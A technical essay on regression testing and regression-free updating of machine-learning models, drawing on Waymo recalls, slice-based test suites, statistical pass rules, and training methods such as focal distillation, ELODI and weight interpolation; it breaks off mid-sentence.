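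A regression is also possible. If no car entered a closure between late June and the end of September, something probably changed around 1 October, such as the software, the routes or the amount of roadwork. But Rivers gives only the dates, and 1 October may just be when Waymo's review began. None of the documents gives the number of freeway miles driven or closures encountered, so the June update could even have lowered the rate of these incidents. The June recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles, while the new one also covers the sixth generation. If sixth-generation cars were involved in the autumn, the June recall never applied to them. Running the June software on simulations of the autumn closures could help Waymo tell whether the software had regressed.

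The school-bus failure behind the 2025 recall was a regression, since it appeared only with one release. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA is reviewing whether Waymo's update solved the problem, because most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when the company said installation was complete.

A letter from the Austin school district, which NHTSA published, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November 2025 assuring the district that updates were in place. The recall report filed with NHTSA, however, shows that installation ran until 17 November, so some of those five passes may have involved cars without the update. The delay can't explain violations in 2026, but the update may have removed the new fault and left an older cause in place.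 According to the same report, Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses, which implies that cars had sometimes done so before the faulty release.

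## What should a regression suite contain, and what can it detect?

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests, with a pass rule for each slice, that every new model must go through. It is meant to catch faults such as Waymo's school-bus error before release. The team must choose the inputs and decide how large a drop on each slice should stop a release. The pass rules are hard to set because many slices contain too few examples to tell a real drop from chance.

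### Past failures and their variants

A regression suite should start with the failures the team has already fixed, since people may have dropped the precautions that covered them. It should test variations of each failure as well as the recorded image. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, an NVIDIA position paper, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire engine with a 2025 incident involving the same driving system and a parked school bus with its lights on. They infer that the developer patched the fire-engine case but not the shared cause, mishandling of public service vehicles stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby. Their evidence for the patch is that nobody reported more fire-engine crashes, which may only mean that such crashes are rare. Still, a test that included school buses and ambulances as well as fire engines, at various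 distances and in various light, would show how far a fix extends.

Chang and colleagues also model the benefit of fixing whole groups of related failures. Suppose there are 1,000 undiscovered failures in 100 groups, and each round of updating reveals one failure at random. If the team tries to fix only that failure and succeeds half the time, the formula gives about 15,000 rounds to fix everything. If the team tries to fix the whole group and succeeds a quarter of the time, the formula gives about 2,100. The model assumes that no update undoes an earlier fix, so it leaves out the regressions that the suite is meant to detect.

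Variants also allow a more sensible pass rule than a single image, which either passes or fails and can flip by chance after retraining. Li, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, measured an average regression rate of 1.53% on small image datasets after changing only the seed. In a suite of 200 single-image tests, each with a 99% chance of passing, at least one would fail in 87% of releases.

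With 50 variants of each past failure, the team can tolerate a few misses. Suppose it allows three. A model that handles 98% of such variants then passes the test 98% of the time, and one that handles 80% passes less than 1% of the time. But a model that handles 90% still passes a quarter of the time, so the test detects large drops much more reliably than small ones. These figures assume the variants are independent. Fifty altered copies of one photo are not independent, so the variants should show different people in different places.

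Some teams publish tests of this kind. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, link to test reports on its driving model. One report compares the model's proposed path with the path a human driver took through a complicated scene with traffic cones. To use this comparison in a regression suite, a team would also need a pass rule, such as a maximum distance between the two paths.

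### Slices tied to hazards

A regression suite built from past failures covers only what has already gone wrong. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, starts from hazards instead. Engineers list the conditions in which missing a pedestrian would be dangerous, with a language model suggesting candidates. They weight each slice by how severe the consequences would be, how common the condition is, how hard it is for the detector, and how likely good average results are to make people overconfident. Pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles got the highest weight (0.23), followed by night (0.19), and motion blur got the lowest (0.05).

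Hüger tested the method on 1,000 frames of driving footage by selecting the 200 with the highest total weight. In 98.5% of them, the frame belonged to a weighted slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames. Most of this gain follows from the definition, because only frames in a weighted slice count and 634 of the 1,000 were in none. A random sample could therefore hardly have scored much above 37%. The detector was also very weak, missing 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the selected ones.

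A regression suite should report how much evidence it has for each slice. The 1,000 frames included only two at night and three with glare. The method selected both night frames, but no selection rule could make two frames enough to assess night driving. Hüger's protocol still reports the result for such a slice but marks the evidence as weak.

The trial also illustrates a risk in assigning images to slices automatically. A detector tagged frames with small, crowded or partly hidden pedestrians, so a pedestrian it missed entirely did not count towards putting a frame in those slices. If a team used the model under test to assign the tags, the slices would change with every release. Human labels, or a separate tagging program that stays the same, would keep the slices fixed.

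### Slices that already work

Retraining often worsens performance on slices that nobody was worried about, so the suite needs these too. It also needs images on which the model should report nothing. Larsen and colleagues included 3,071 examinations after which doctors had recalled women who turned out not to have cancer. The old version of the mammography program gave 774 of these examinations the top risk score, and the new version gave it to 963. A suite containing only cancers would have missed this increase.

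Another gap can come from the equipment. All the Norwegian mammograms came from one model of X-ray machine, so the comparison can't show how the update affects results on images from other machines. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down about 40,000 mammography studies by manufacturer and software version, and one version accounts for only 136 of them. At the Norwegian programme's cancer rate of about 0.8%, that slice would contain about one cancer.

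Alavian, Cui and Wang (2022), in *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how engineers at Woven Planet, now Woven by Toyota, look for such patterns. Their software records the properties and results of every test sample, so engineers can sort hundreds of thousands of samples in under a minute. Their planner, the component that chooses the car's path, had many frontal collisions in testing, and sorting the scenes showed that it often failed to stop behind a vehicle ahead. After they added more scenes of cars slowing behind others, frontal collisions fell to a third of their earlier level. The same records could show whether the new planner brakes when it shouldn't, but the article gives no figures for that.

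Old tests can become irrelevant. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a medical-device paper that an FDA research programme partly supported, uses "retention" to mean a new model's performance on earlier datasets. Low retention may be a concern if those datasets represent part of the population the device currently serves. By that standard, a hospital could drop images from a scanner it has scrapped, but a carmaker should keep images from an old camera while cars with that camera are still on the road.

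### Crossed slices and slices nobody has defined

A model may do well on wheelchair users and well at night but badly on wheelchair users at night. Testing combinations of slices can expose this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no properties give 20 single slices, 180 slices that combine two properties and 960 that combine three.

Codlin and colleagues divided the people in their tuberculosis study into eight slices by age, sex and whether they had had the disease before. The smallest slice, younger women with past tuberculosis, had 54 people, three of whom had the disease at the time. The AUC on this slice fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but the new version's confidence interval ran from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 1.00. The only significant change was an improvement among older men with past tuberculosis, from 0.63 to 0.72. It therefore makes sense to set pass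 rules only for combinations that the hazard analysis singles out, and to report the others for information.

Software can help a team look for slices it hasn't defined among the negative flips. The library described in Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview* plots how new errors are distributed across classes, but a slice such as bicycles lying on the ground has no class of its own. *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses language models to look for such slices. One model proposes conditions that might cause errors, and another, which can read images, scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. On the researchers' benchmark, 73% of the ten top-ranked objects were correct matches, compared with 63% for the best earlier method.

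To find regressions, a team could run the same search using negative flips instead of errors. The search tries many conditions and keeps the steepest trend for each, among groups that can have as few as five objects, so some patterns will be coincidences. Before adding a new slice to the suite, the team should check it on fresh images, because the flips used to find a slice can't also be used to confirm it.

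### When the tests change along with the model

A score can also change because the team changed the test. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, could pick the physically possible video in each of 506 pairs. They ran each pair under four settings for how much of the video the model used. They then found a bug in their test software that averaged meaningless zeros into the scores. Fixing it raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, but changed the results on 11 pairs. Eight of those went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

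A deliberate change to the scoring affected 214 pairs. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% even though the number of correct pairs fell from 228 to 226, because the percentage left out pairs on which the four settings split two against two, and there were more of those after the change. V-JEPA 2 did about as well as guessing, so its answers may be easier to flip than those of a competent detector. Still, the experiment shows why a team should record the version of its test software and rerun the old model whenever that software changes.

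The same applies to slice definitions. Suppose the team widens the wheelchair slice to include 50 people on mobility scooters, of whom both models detect 49. The new model now detects 124 of 150 people, or 82.7%. The old model scores 89.3% on the wider slice, so the drop is 6.7 points, and among wheelchair users it is ten points. Comparing the new model's score with the 85% on file for the old model, which was measured on the original slice, would show a drop of only about two points. Rerunning the old model and reporting both definitions for one release shows the full drop on each.

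Correcting labels can bias the comparison if the team checks only the new model's errors. Some of the objects labeled as wheelchair users that it missed may turn out to be mannequins, and deleting those labels raises its score. The old model may have missed other mannequins that nobody checked. It is fairer to review every input on which either model was wrong, and ideally a sample on which both were right, without telling the reviewers which model made which error.

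*Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography* describes a clinic in Mainz that saved its ultrasound scans and ran them again after a major software update. In the first 110 patients, the program analysed 176 nodules before the update and 194 after it, because it had become better at separating nodules that lay close together. Percentages based on the two counts aren't directly comparable, so a suite needs a fixed list of objects drawn up by people. The manufacturer had also used data from Mainz to train the update, so some of the saved scans may have been training data. The cleaner evidence came from 23 new patients, where the program agreed with the doctor on 32 of 33 nodules.

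### Is a drop larger than chance would produce?

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two models on the same inputs. It ignores inputs that both models got right or both got wrong, since these don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good on the slice, each remaining input is equally likely to be a negative or a positive flip. Among the 100 wheelchair users there were 14 negative flips and 4 positive ones. If the models were equally good, the chance of 14 or more negative flips out of 18 would be 1.5%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.031.

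That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a team that had tested only this slice would call the drop significant. But if a suite tests 40 slices and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, assuming independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each. About half of the false alarms would be apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one false drop would still be 64%. Real slices overlap, and the exact test is somewhat conservative on small samples, so the true figures would be lower, but still far above 5%.

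The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The wheelchair result is far from meeting that limit. With 18 flips, even a split of 16 negative to 2 positive would narrowly miss it (p = 0.0013), so only 17 to 1 or 18 to 0 would be significant. Adding slices to the suite lowers the limit further, which makes a drop on any one slice harder to detect.

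A team can make this less strict by deciding in advance which slices matter most. It could split four of the five percentage points among five critical slices, giving each a limit of 0.008, and leave the last point for the other 35. A split of 15 to 3 among wheelchair users would then count as a regression, though 14 to 4, with a p-value of 0.031, still would not. Alternatively, the team can treat 0.031 as a reason to collect more data. If 300 more wheelchair users showed flips at the same rates, 42 would be negative and 12 positive, and the p-value would be far below 0.001. The new test needs no correction for 40 slices, because the team chose the slice before seeing the new data.

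### Showing that any drop is small

A test for differences puts the burden of proof on the wrong side for a safety decision, because its default conclusion is that nothing has changed. A team with few wheelchair users in its test set will rarely find a significant drop, so it could release a model that has become much worse at detecting them.

Suppose the new model had produced 8 negative and 6 positive flips on the 100 wheelchair users. The p-value would be 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall would run from about −9 to +5 points, so the data would be compatible with a serious loss. Larsen and colleagues reported no difference between the two versions after finding 23 gains and 24 losses among 200 interval cancers, but the same calculation gives an interval from about −7 to +6 points.

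Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. The team first sets a margin, the largest drop it would accept, and the new model passes only if the data show, with a stated confidence, that any drop is smaller. With few examples, the confidence interval is wide and the model fails, so the team has a reason to collect more.

If the two models are truly equally good, the number of inputs needed is approximately

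n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

where the flip rate is the share of inputs that flip in either direction. The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a model whose drop is as large as the margin, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed. At a flip rate of 14%, the formula gives these sizes.

| Margin | Inputs needed in the slice |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 |
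| 5 points | 350 |
| 2 points | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 8,700 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of inputs needed. If the new model is truly one point worse, showing that it is less than two points worse also takes about 8,700 inputs. Training methods that reduce flips lower the number of inputs needed proportionally.

When a release must pass on every slice, no Bonferroni correction is necessary, because a model with an unacceptable drop on any slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test. But this requirement also rejects good models. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, its chance of passing all 40 is about 1 in 7,500. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 6,100 inputs per slice at a two-point margin, or roughly 245,000 in total if the slices didn't overlap. Few teams can test every slice this strictly, so they have to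 save narrow margins for the most dangerous ones.

The margin should depend on how much harm a drop would do, which statistics can't determine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a 5% margin when comparing Google's mammography program with the first radiologist to read each scan. The program correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the radiologists, and passed. If the margin was in percentage points, it would have allowed almost 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The program also detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists, which may justify some extra false alarms. A detector update that misses more wheelchair users has no comparable benefit for them.

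### Blocking a release and raising a warning

A team can combine the margin with the confidence interval to decide what happens to a release. If even the favourable end of the interval is a drop larger than the margin, the suite blocks the release. If the unfavourable end is within the margin, the slice passes. Otherwise, the suite raises a warning, and someone has to collect more data or justify the release in writing. With a two-point margin and a one-sided 95% limit at each end, the four slices from the earlier example give these results.

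| Slice | Negative / positive flips | Change in recall | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daytime | 150 / 150 | 0.0 | −0.3 to +0.3 | Pass |
| Night | 40 / 140 | +10.0 | +7.9 to +12.1 | Pass |
| Rain | 30 / 20 | −2.0 | −4.3 to +0.3 | Warning |
| Wheelchair users | 14 / 4 | −10.0 | −16.8 to −3.2 | Block |

The wheelchair drop blocks the release here even though it did not meet the Bonferroni limit. The rule causes more false blocks but misses fewer real drops. It still blocks an unchanged slice much less than 5% of the time, because a block requires evidence of a drop of more than two points. On less dangerous slices, a team could use a wider margin or issue warnings instead of blocking.

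Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that automates such decisions. Continuous integration is the practice of testing software automatically after every change. Users write a condition, such as requiring the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, and the system uses confidence intervals to evaluate it as true, false or unknown. Users choose in advance whether "unknown" counts as a pass or a failure, and it should count as a failure for any slice where a miss could kill someone. The published system handles only accuracy and the share of changed predictions, so a team would have to apply it to each slice separately.

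Minimum scores also matter, because a slice can show no regression and still perform unacceptably. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes 12 criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. One compares the software with a model of an attentive human driver in simulated conflicts, such as another road user cutting in. Waymo groups these scenarios and sets a different minimum score for each group. Another criterion checks for regressions in predicted collision rates compared with earlier releases. A failed requirement doesn't automatically block a release, but Waymo tracks it if the risk is above "Very Low". The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't judge how strict the criteria are.

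Rules that require an improvement are just as sensitive to chance. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), which automates the adaptation of medical imaging models to new hospitals, accepts a new model only if it improves by a minimum amount on labelled images. The paper reports that this rule can reject a good update when the gain measured on those images is lower than the true gain, and accept a harmful one when it is higher.

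### Getting more out of few examples

Pooling similar slices gives larger samples but can hide a regression in one of them. A team might combine its 100 wheelchair users with 300 people pushing prams, on the assumption that an update affects both alike. If the update instead caused a ten-point drop among the wheelchair users and no change among the others, the pooled result would show a drop of only 2.5 points.

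A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling the slices and treating each one separately. It assumes that the true changes on all slices come from a common distribution and pulls each slice's estimate towards the average, most strongly for slices with little data. Suppose the average change is zero. If true changes typically differ by about 2 points between slices, the estimate for wheelchair users shrinks from −10 to −1.9 points. If they typically differ by 6 points, it shrinks only to −6.8. The team must estimate this spread from the data, which is hard with few slices. The method also assumes that the team has no reason to expect wheelchair users to react differently from other slices. If wheelchairs are rare in the training data, the team does have such a reason, and shrinkage could make a real loss look small.

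Simulated images can supply rare cases in any quantity. Using them assumes that an update changes the detector's results on simulated wheelchair users about as often, and in the same direction, as on real ones. A team can check this on slices with plenty of real images, though that is only indirect evidence for rare slices. The number of images can also overstate the amount of evidence. If 3,000 images show only 30 different simulated wheelchair users, 100 times each, and results for the same figure have a correlation of 0.1, the images provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. Consecutive video frames of one pedestrian cause the same problem, so a team should count people or scenes instead of frames.

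Simulation can quickly test a whole vehicle in many situations. Waymo (2022) wrote that it could run a new release through thousands of scenarios within hours, including ones from its test track, real driving and purely synthetic sources. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that replaying recordings isn't enough, because the other road users in a recording don't react when the new software brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which they do. A suite of recorded images has the same limit. It can show that a detector now misses a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have seen the person a moment later and stopped in time.

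Sequential testing saves labels by letting a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value as new batches arrive raises the false-alarm rate, so the team needs a method designed for repeated checks. One simple method starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each negative flip and by 0.5 after each positive flip, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the slice hasn't got worse, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. After the 14 negative and 4 positive flips, the score is 18.2, though it could have reached 20 earlier if the flips had come in a different order. The guarantee requires the team to fix the multipliers in advance and to draw each new input from the same population. A team that started with the easiest footage and moved on to harder streets would break the second condition.

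### How a reused test set wears out

Each time a team uses a test result to decide what to try next, some information about the test set leaks into the next model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that after this happens, the set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense. Choosing the best of several models is a simple example. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true recall of 85% on wheelchair users, and tests each on the same 100 wheelchair users. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the highest score would average about 92%. If each pair of versions disagreed on only 14 of the people, it would still average about 90%.

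Renggli and colleagues work out how large a test set must be to withstand this. After each of H models, the developer learns only whether it passed or failed, so there are at most 2^H possible sequences of results. If the test set is large enough to give the right answer in every one, it doesn't matter how the developer reacts to the results. To estimate accuracy to within five points for 32 models, with a 99.99% chance that every answer is right, the system needs 6,279 labelled examples. To estimate it to within one point, it needs about 157,000. After testing 32 models, the system requests a new test set and releases the old one to the developers.

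Keeping the results secret from developers reduces the one-point figure to about 63,000. For tests that models rarely pass, the system can instead report each result to the developer but ask for a new test set as soon as a model passes. Until then every result is "fail", so the developer learns very little and the smaller test set is enough.

Reporting a pass or fail for each of 40 slices reveals much more. By the same reasoning, 32 models could produce 2^1,280 histories of results, and each slice would need about 180,000 examples even with a five-point margin of error. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops methods for the smaller test sets common in medicine. These methods limit how much detail developers see about the results. In the paper's experiments, they approved more acceptable updates than existing approaches while protecting against overfitting.

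These calculations describe the worst case, and experience with large public test sets has been much better. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and that the best models still did well on newly collected images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models generally scored lower on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but those that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, which suggests little or no overfitting.

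A regression suite is less protected than ImageNet against overfitting from repeated use. Its slices may have 100 examples instead of 50,000, and detecting a pedestrian has only two outcomes, while the ImageNet result partly depends on there being many classes. Engineers also study individual failures in a suite and collect training images that resemble them, which passes information about the suite into training much more directly than an accuracy figure does. A team can therefore split each slice in two. Engineers may look at one part as much as they like, while a separate group keeps the other part sealed and reports only whether a release candidate passes. When the two parts start to give different results, the open part is no longer a reliable test.

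Replacing a sealed set of wheelchair users means finding new ones, which takes a lot of work. Labelling only the inputs on which the two models disagree reduces the labelling but not the search. Renggli and colleagues calculate that if the models differ on 10% of predictions, about 2,200 labels per update are enough to compare their accuracy to within one point. But those 2,200 are the disagreements in a test set of about 22,000, so a team would need about 22,000 wheelchair users. If wheelchair users are 1% of pedestrians, the team would have to search through about 2.2 million pedestrians to find that many, and it can't use the detector it is testing to do the search.

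## Can training preserve what the old model got right?

A regression suite can only reject a bad update. The team then has to train another model, which may get worse on a different slice. Several research groups have therefore changed training to penalize a new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right.

### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues use "positive-congruent training" to mean any method that tries to lower both the error rate and the NFR. Their simplest attempt gave extra weight to training images that the old model had classified correctly. It barely helped on ImageNet, and on photographs of plants and animals it raised the NFR from 7.8% to 11.1%. They found it hard to choose a weight large enough to have an effect without making the model memorise those images.

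Their better method, focal distillation, builds on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts these into probabilities. Focal distillation adds a penalty to each training image's cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (α + β × r) × d

Here d is the distance between the two models' outputs, such as half the sum of the squared differences between their logits. The indicator r is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. Yan and colleagues mostly used λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5, so the distance has a weight of 6 on images the old model got right and 1 on the rest. These are their results for training a ResNet-18 a second time on the same ImageNet data.

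| Training of the second model | Error rate | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation, comparing probabilities | 30.63% | 2.50% |
| Focal distillation, comparing logits | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Old and new versions both ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed more than 60% of the negative flips but increased error by about 0.2 points. The ensembles did even better, but a car would have to run 16 networks on every frame.

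Focal distillation removed positive flips too. The error rates imply that positive and negative flips together fell from about 12.8% of images to 4.5%. If a slice follows the average, a non-inferiority test on that slice would need about a third as many inputs.

The base weight α was essential. With α = 0 and β = 1, which applies the penalty only where the old model was right, the NFR fell only to 5.25%, while ordinary distillation, which weights every image equally, reached 3.90%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model must learn the old one's behaviour from all the images, including those the old model got wrong. Focusing too heavily on the images the old model got right also failed, with β = 20 giving an NFR of 6.94% and an error rate of 33.55%.

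### The price when there is something new to learn

Training the same network twice on the same data is the easiest case for distillation, because the second model has no new information that the penalty could stop it from using. A real update usually brings new images or a better network. In *Supplementary Materials for Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues changed both, replacing a ResNet-18 trained on half of ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained on all of it. Focal distillation cut the NFR from 3.56% to 2.34%, but raised the new model's error rate from 23.81% to 28.56%.

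The next table shows this alongside their other updates, using the version that compares probabilities. The last two columns are in images per 10,000, relative to ordinary training.

| What changed | Negative flips avoided | Extra errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the random seed | 394 | 34 |
| Larger network | 199 | 47 |
| Twice as many images per class | 109 | 155 |
| Larger network and twice the data | 122 | 475 |

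In the last row, the team would avoid 122 negative flips but give up nearly 600 corrections of old errors. That is a poor trade unless a new error does several times as much harm as an old one. A new error can be that much worse when people have learned to work around the old ones, but a pedestrian the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether the error is new or old.

*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports an even larger loss of accuracy in a similar experiment. The old ResNet-18 had an error rate of 34.26%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on twice the data had an error rate of 24.66%, but with focal distillation the rate was 33.06%, only 1.2 points better than the old model. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a related pattern in language models, where a compatibility method reduced negative flips most when the two versions performed about equally well.

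Fine-tuning from the old weights reduces regressions. When the data doubled and the network stayed the same, plain fine-tuning gave an NFR of 3.28% and an error rate of 24.92%. Adding focal distillation on the logits cut the NFR to 2.39% and barely changed the error rate (24.91%). Training from scratch gave a lower error rate, 23.65%, but a higher NFR, 3.98%.

### Averaging out chance

ELODI gets most of the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. It is based on an explanation of why ensembles produce fewer flips. When the same network is trained many times with different seeds, its logits for a given image scatter around a mean. Averaging m networks divides the variance of the logits by m. Two large ensembles of the same network therefore give nearly identical logits, and few images flip between them. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 and found that the differences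 between random ensembles shrank about as predicted. If the old and new networks have different designs, their means differ too, and some flips remain however large the ensembles are.

To use this method, a team trains eight copies of the new network with different seeds. It then trains a ninth to match the average of their logits for the ten highest-scoring classes, and releases only the ninth. The methods compare as follows for an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

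| Training of the new model | Error rate | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.66% | 4.30% |
| Focal distillation | 26.32% | 2.90% |
| ELODI | 23.10% | 2.11% |
| Ensembles of 8 | 22.44% | 1.95% |

ELODI lowered both figures because it pulls the new model towards a better version of itself instead of towards the old model. The NFR of 2.11% assumes that the team trained the old model with ELODI too. If the old model was trained normally, adding a penalty that ties the new model to it gives an NFR of about 2.5%. ELODI also requires training nine networks for every release, which is a lot for a large detector. A team that retrains its models several times to control for chance already does part of that training.

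ELODI removes flips that come from chance, but it can't prevent a drop caused by the new data. If the night images make all eight copies worse on wheelchair users, their average will be worse too, and the ninth network will learn to match it.

### Mixing the old and new versions

A team can also train the new model normally and combine it with the old one afterwards. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, average the two models' weights:

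released weights = a × old weights + (1 − a) × new weights

They tested this on text classifiers, with ten seeds per experiment. When they added more data of the same kind, the method, with a suitable value of a, cut the NFR from 3.3% to 1.4% on requests to a voice assistant, from 3.0% to 0.8% on banking queries, and from 3.4% to 1.5% on news articles. Accuracy was unchanged on two of the three datasets and 0.7 points lower on the banking queries. When the update added new classes, the method helped less, and it didn't help at all on the news articles.

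Interpolating between the old and new models' weights requires training the new model from the old weights. When Schumann and colleagues started from the pretrained network instead, the new model ended up about three times as far from the old one, and the interpolated models were much less accurate than either the old or the new model.

The method is attractive in practice because the team can choose the mixture after training. In an afternoon, it can score ten mixtures on every slice in its suite and see how much of the improvement at night it would give up to recover performance on wheelchair users. It should then confirm the choice on other wheelchair users. These experiments used training sets of at most 1,500 texts, so they are only weak evidence about detectors.

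Other methods keep both models running and combine their predictions. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) trains a component that sets how much weight each version gets, and reports an average of 62% fewer regression errors on language tasks. This depends on recognising inputs where the new version is likely to fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict such failures in language models and found none that works everywhere.

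A more cautious design keeps the model's answers the same and only adds the ability to decline a question. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. The researchers set the threshold for declining on held-out images to limit how many correct answers it blocks. An update like this can't introduce new wrong answers, but the most it can do about old ones is decline to give them.

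After updating the model in an image search system, the operator recomputes the stored embeddings gradually, so for a while some come from the old model and some from the new. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) found that accuracy can be lower with a fifth of the collection refreshed than with none. The new model may place a photo closer to the refreshed embedding of a different object than to the old embedding of the right one. The paper proposes a training loss to address this. In Zhao and colleagues' classification test, that loss cut the negative flip rate from 4.30% to 3.35% but raised the error rate from 24.66% to 26.56%.

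### Keeping resistance to altered images

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* proposes RCAT, which extends focal distillation to classifiers that resist small, deliberately chosen alterations to an image. In each training step, RCAT searches for an alteration that fools the model and trains on the altered image. It also trains the new model to imitate a better, already trained model on all images, and to imitate the old model only on altered images that the old model still classifies correctly.

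The researchers compared RCAT with focal distillation on ten updates between published classifiers of small photos. Focal distillation cut the NFR by 1.6 points compared with simply installing the newer model, but the share of images that an attacker could get misclassified rose by 15 points. In the worst update, 40% of images lost the resistance to attack that they had under the old model. RCAT cut the NFR by 1.0 point and left resistance about the same.

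The experiment doesn't show that distillation caused the damage. In the focal distillation runs, robust models were fine-tuned on unaltered images, which could weaken their resistance even without distillation, and there was no run with plain fine-tuning for comparison. Either way, a low NFR on ordinary images doesn't show that an updated detector still copes with a dirty lens or a deliberately altered road sign.

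### Several updates in a row

Zhao and colleagues tested a chain of three networks of increasing size. The NFR between pairs of networks ranged from 3.9% to 4.4% with ordinary training and from 2.0% to 2.3% with ELODI. Because ELODI doesn't tie a model to a particular predecessor, a customer who skips a version gets about the same benefit.

The RCAT researchers ran four successive ImageNet updates, using each finished model as the old model for the next.

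| Update | Installing the newer model | Focal distillation | RCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22% | 2.28% | 1.84% |
| 2 | 2.84% | 3.16% | 2.30% |
| 3 | 2.76% | 2.68% | 2.30% |
| 4 | 2.74% | 2.84% | 2.42% |

Focal distillation was no better than installing each newer model unchanged. RCAT was better each time, but by at most half a point, and the standard deviation from the choice of test images is about a quarter of a point. RCAT's four rates add up to 8.9%, which is the most the chain of updates could have lost from the images the first model got right. The true figure is probably lower because later updates recover some of those images.

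This problem is harder for antivirus software, because new malware arrives daily and retraining on all the old samples soon becomes impractical. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) repeatedly updated detectors using five methods designed to limit forgetting. Even so, an update could make a detector miss 3% to 6% of malware. Adding focal distillation cut these misses by up to half, usually with similar overall performance.

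### From classifiers to detectors

The methods above were built for models that pick one answer from a list, so r in the formula is easy to compute. *FlipGuard* (2024), a method for language models, points out that such penalties are easier to apply in classification because an answer is definitely right or wrong during training. For a detector, r depends on the overlap threshold. The team also has to decide what the new detector should imitate where the old one drew no box. If it learns to draw no box there either, it will keep missing the people the old one missed.

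The nearest evidence from detectors is the replay work on YOLO, which measured average precision instead of flips.

### Protecting a rare slice

All these methods minimise a sum over the training images, so a rare slice has little influence on it. Suppose the old detector found everyone in a set of 8,400 ordinary daytime pedestrians and 100 wheelchair users, and training can fix the night failures in two ways. Option A changes every daytime pedestrian's logit by 0.2 and leaves the wheelchair users' logits unchanged. Option B changes the daytime logits by 0.1 but lowers each wheelchair user's logit by 1. Under option B, a wheelchair user's score of 0.50 would fall to 0.27, below a detection threshold of 0.30.

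| Penalty (half the squared change, summed) | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime pedestrians | 168 | 42 |
| Wheelchair users | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 168 | 92 |
| Total, wheelchair users weighted ten times | 168 | 542 |

The unweighted penalty favours option B, which may lose many of the wheelchair users. The factor of 6 for images the old model got right multiplies every number in the table, so it doesn't affect the choice. Weighting wheelchair users by more than about 2.5 reverses the choice.

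Yan and colleagues wrote their general formula with a weight for each training image, so adding a slice weight w is simple:

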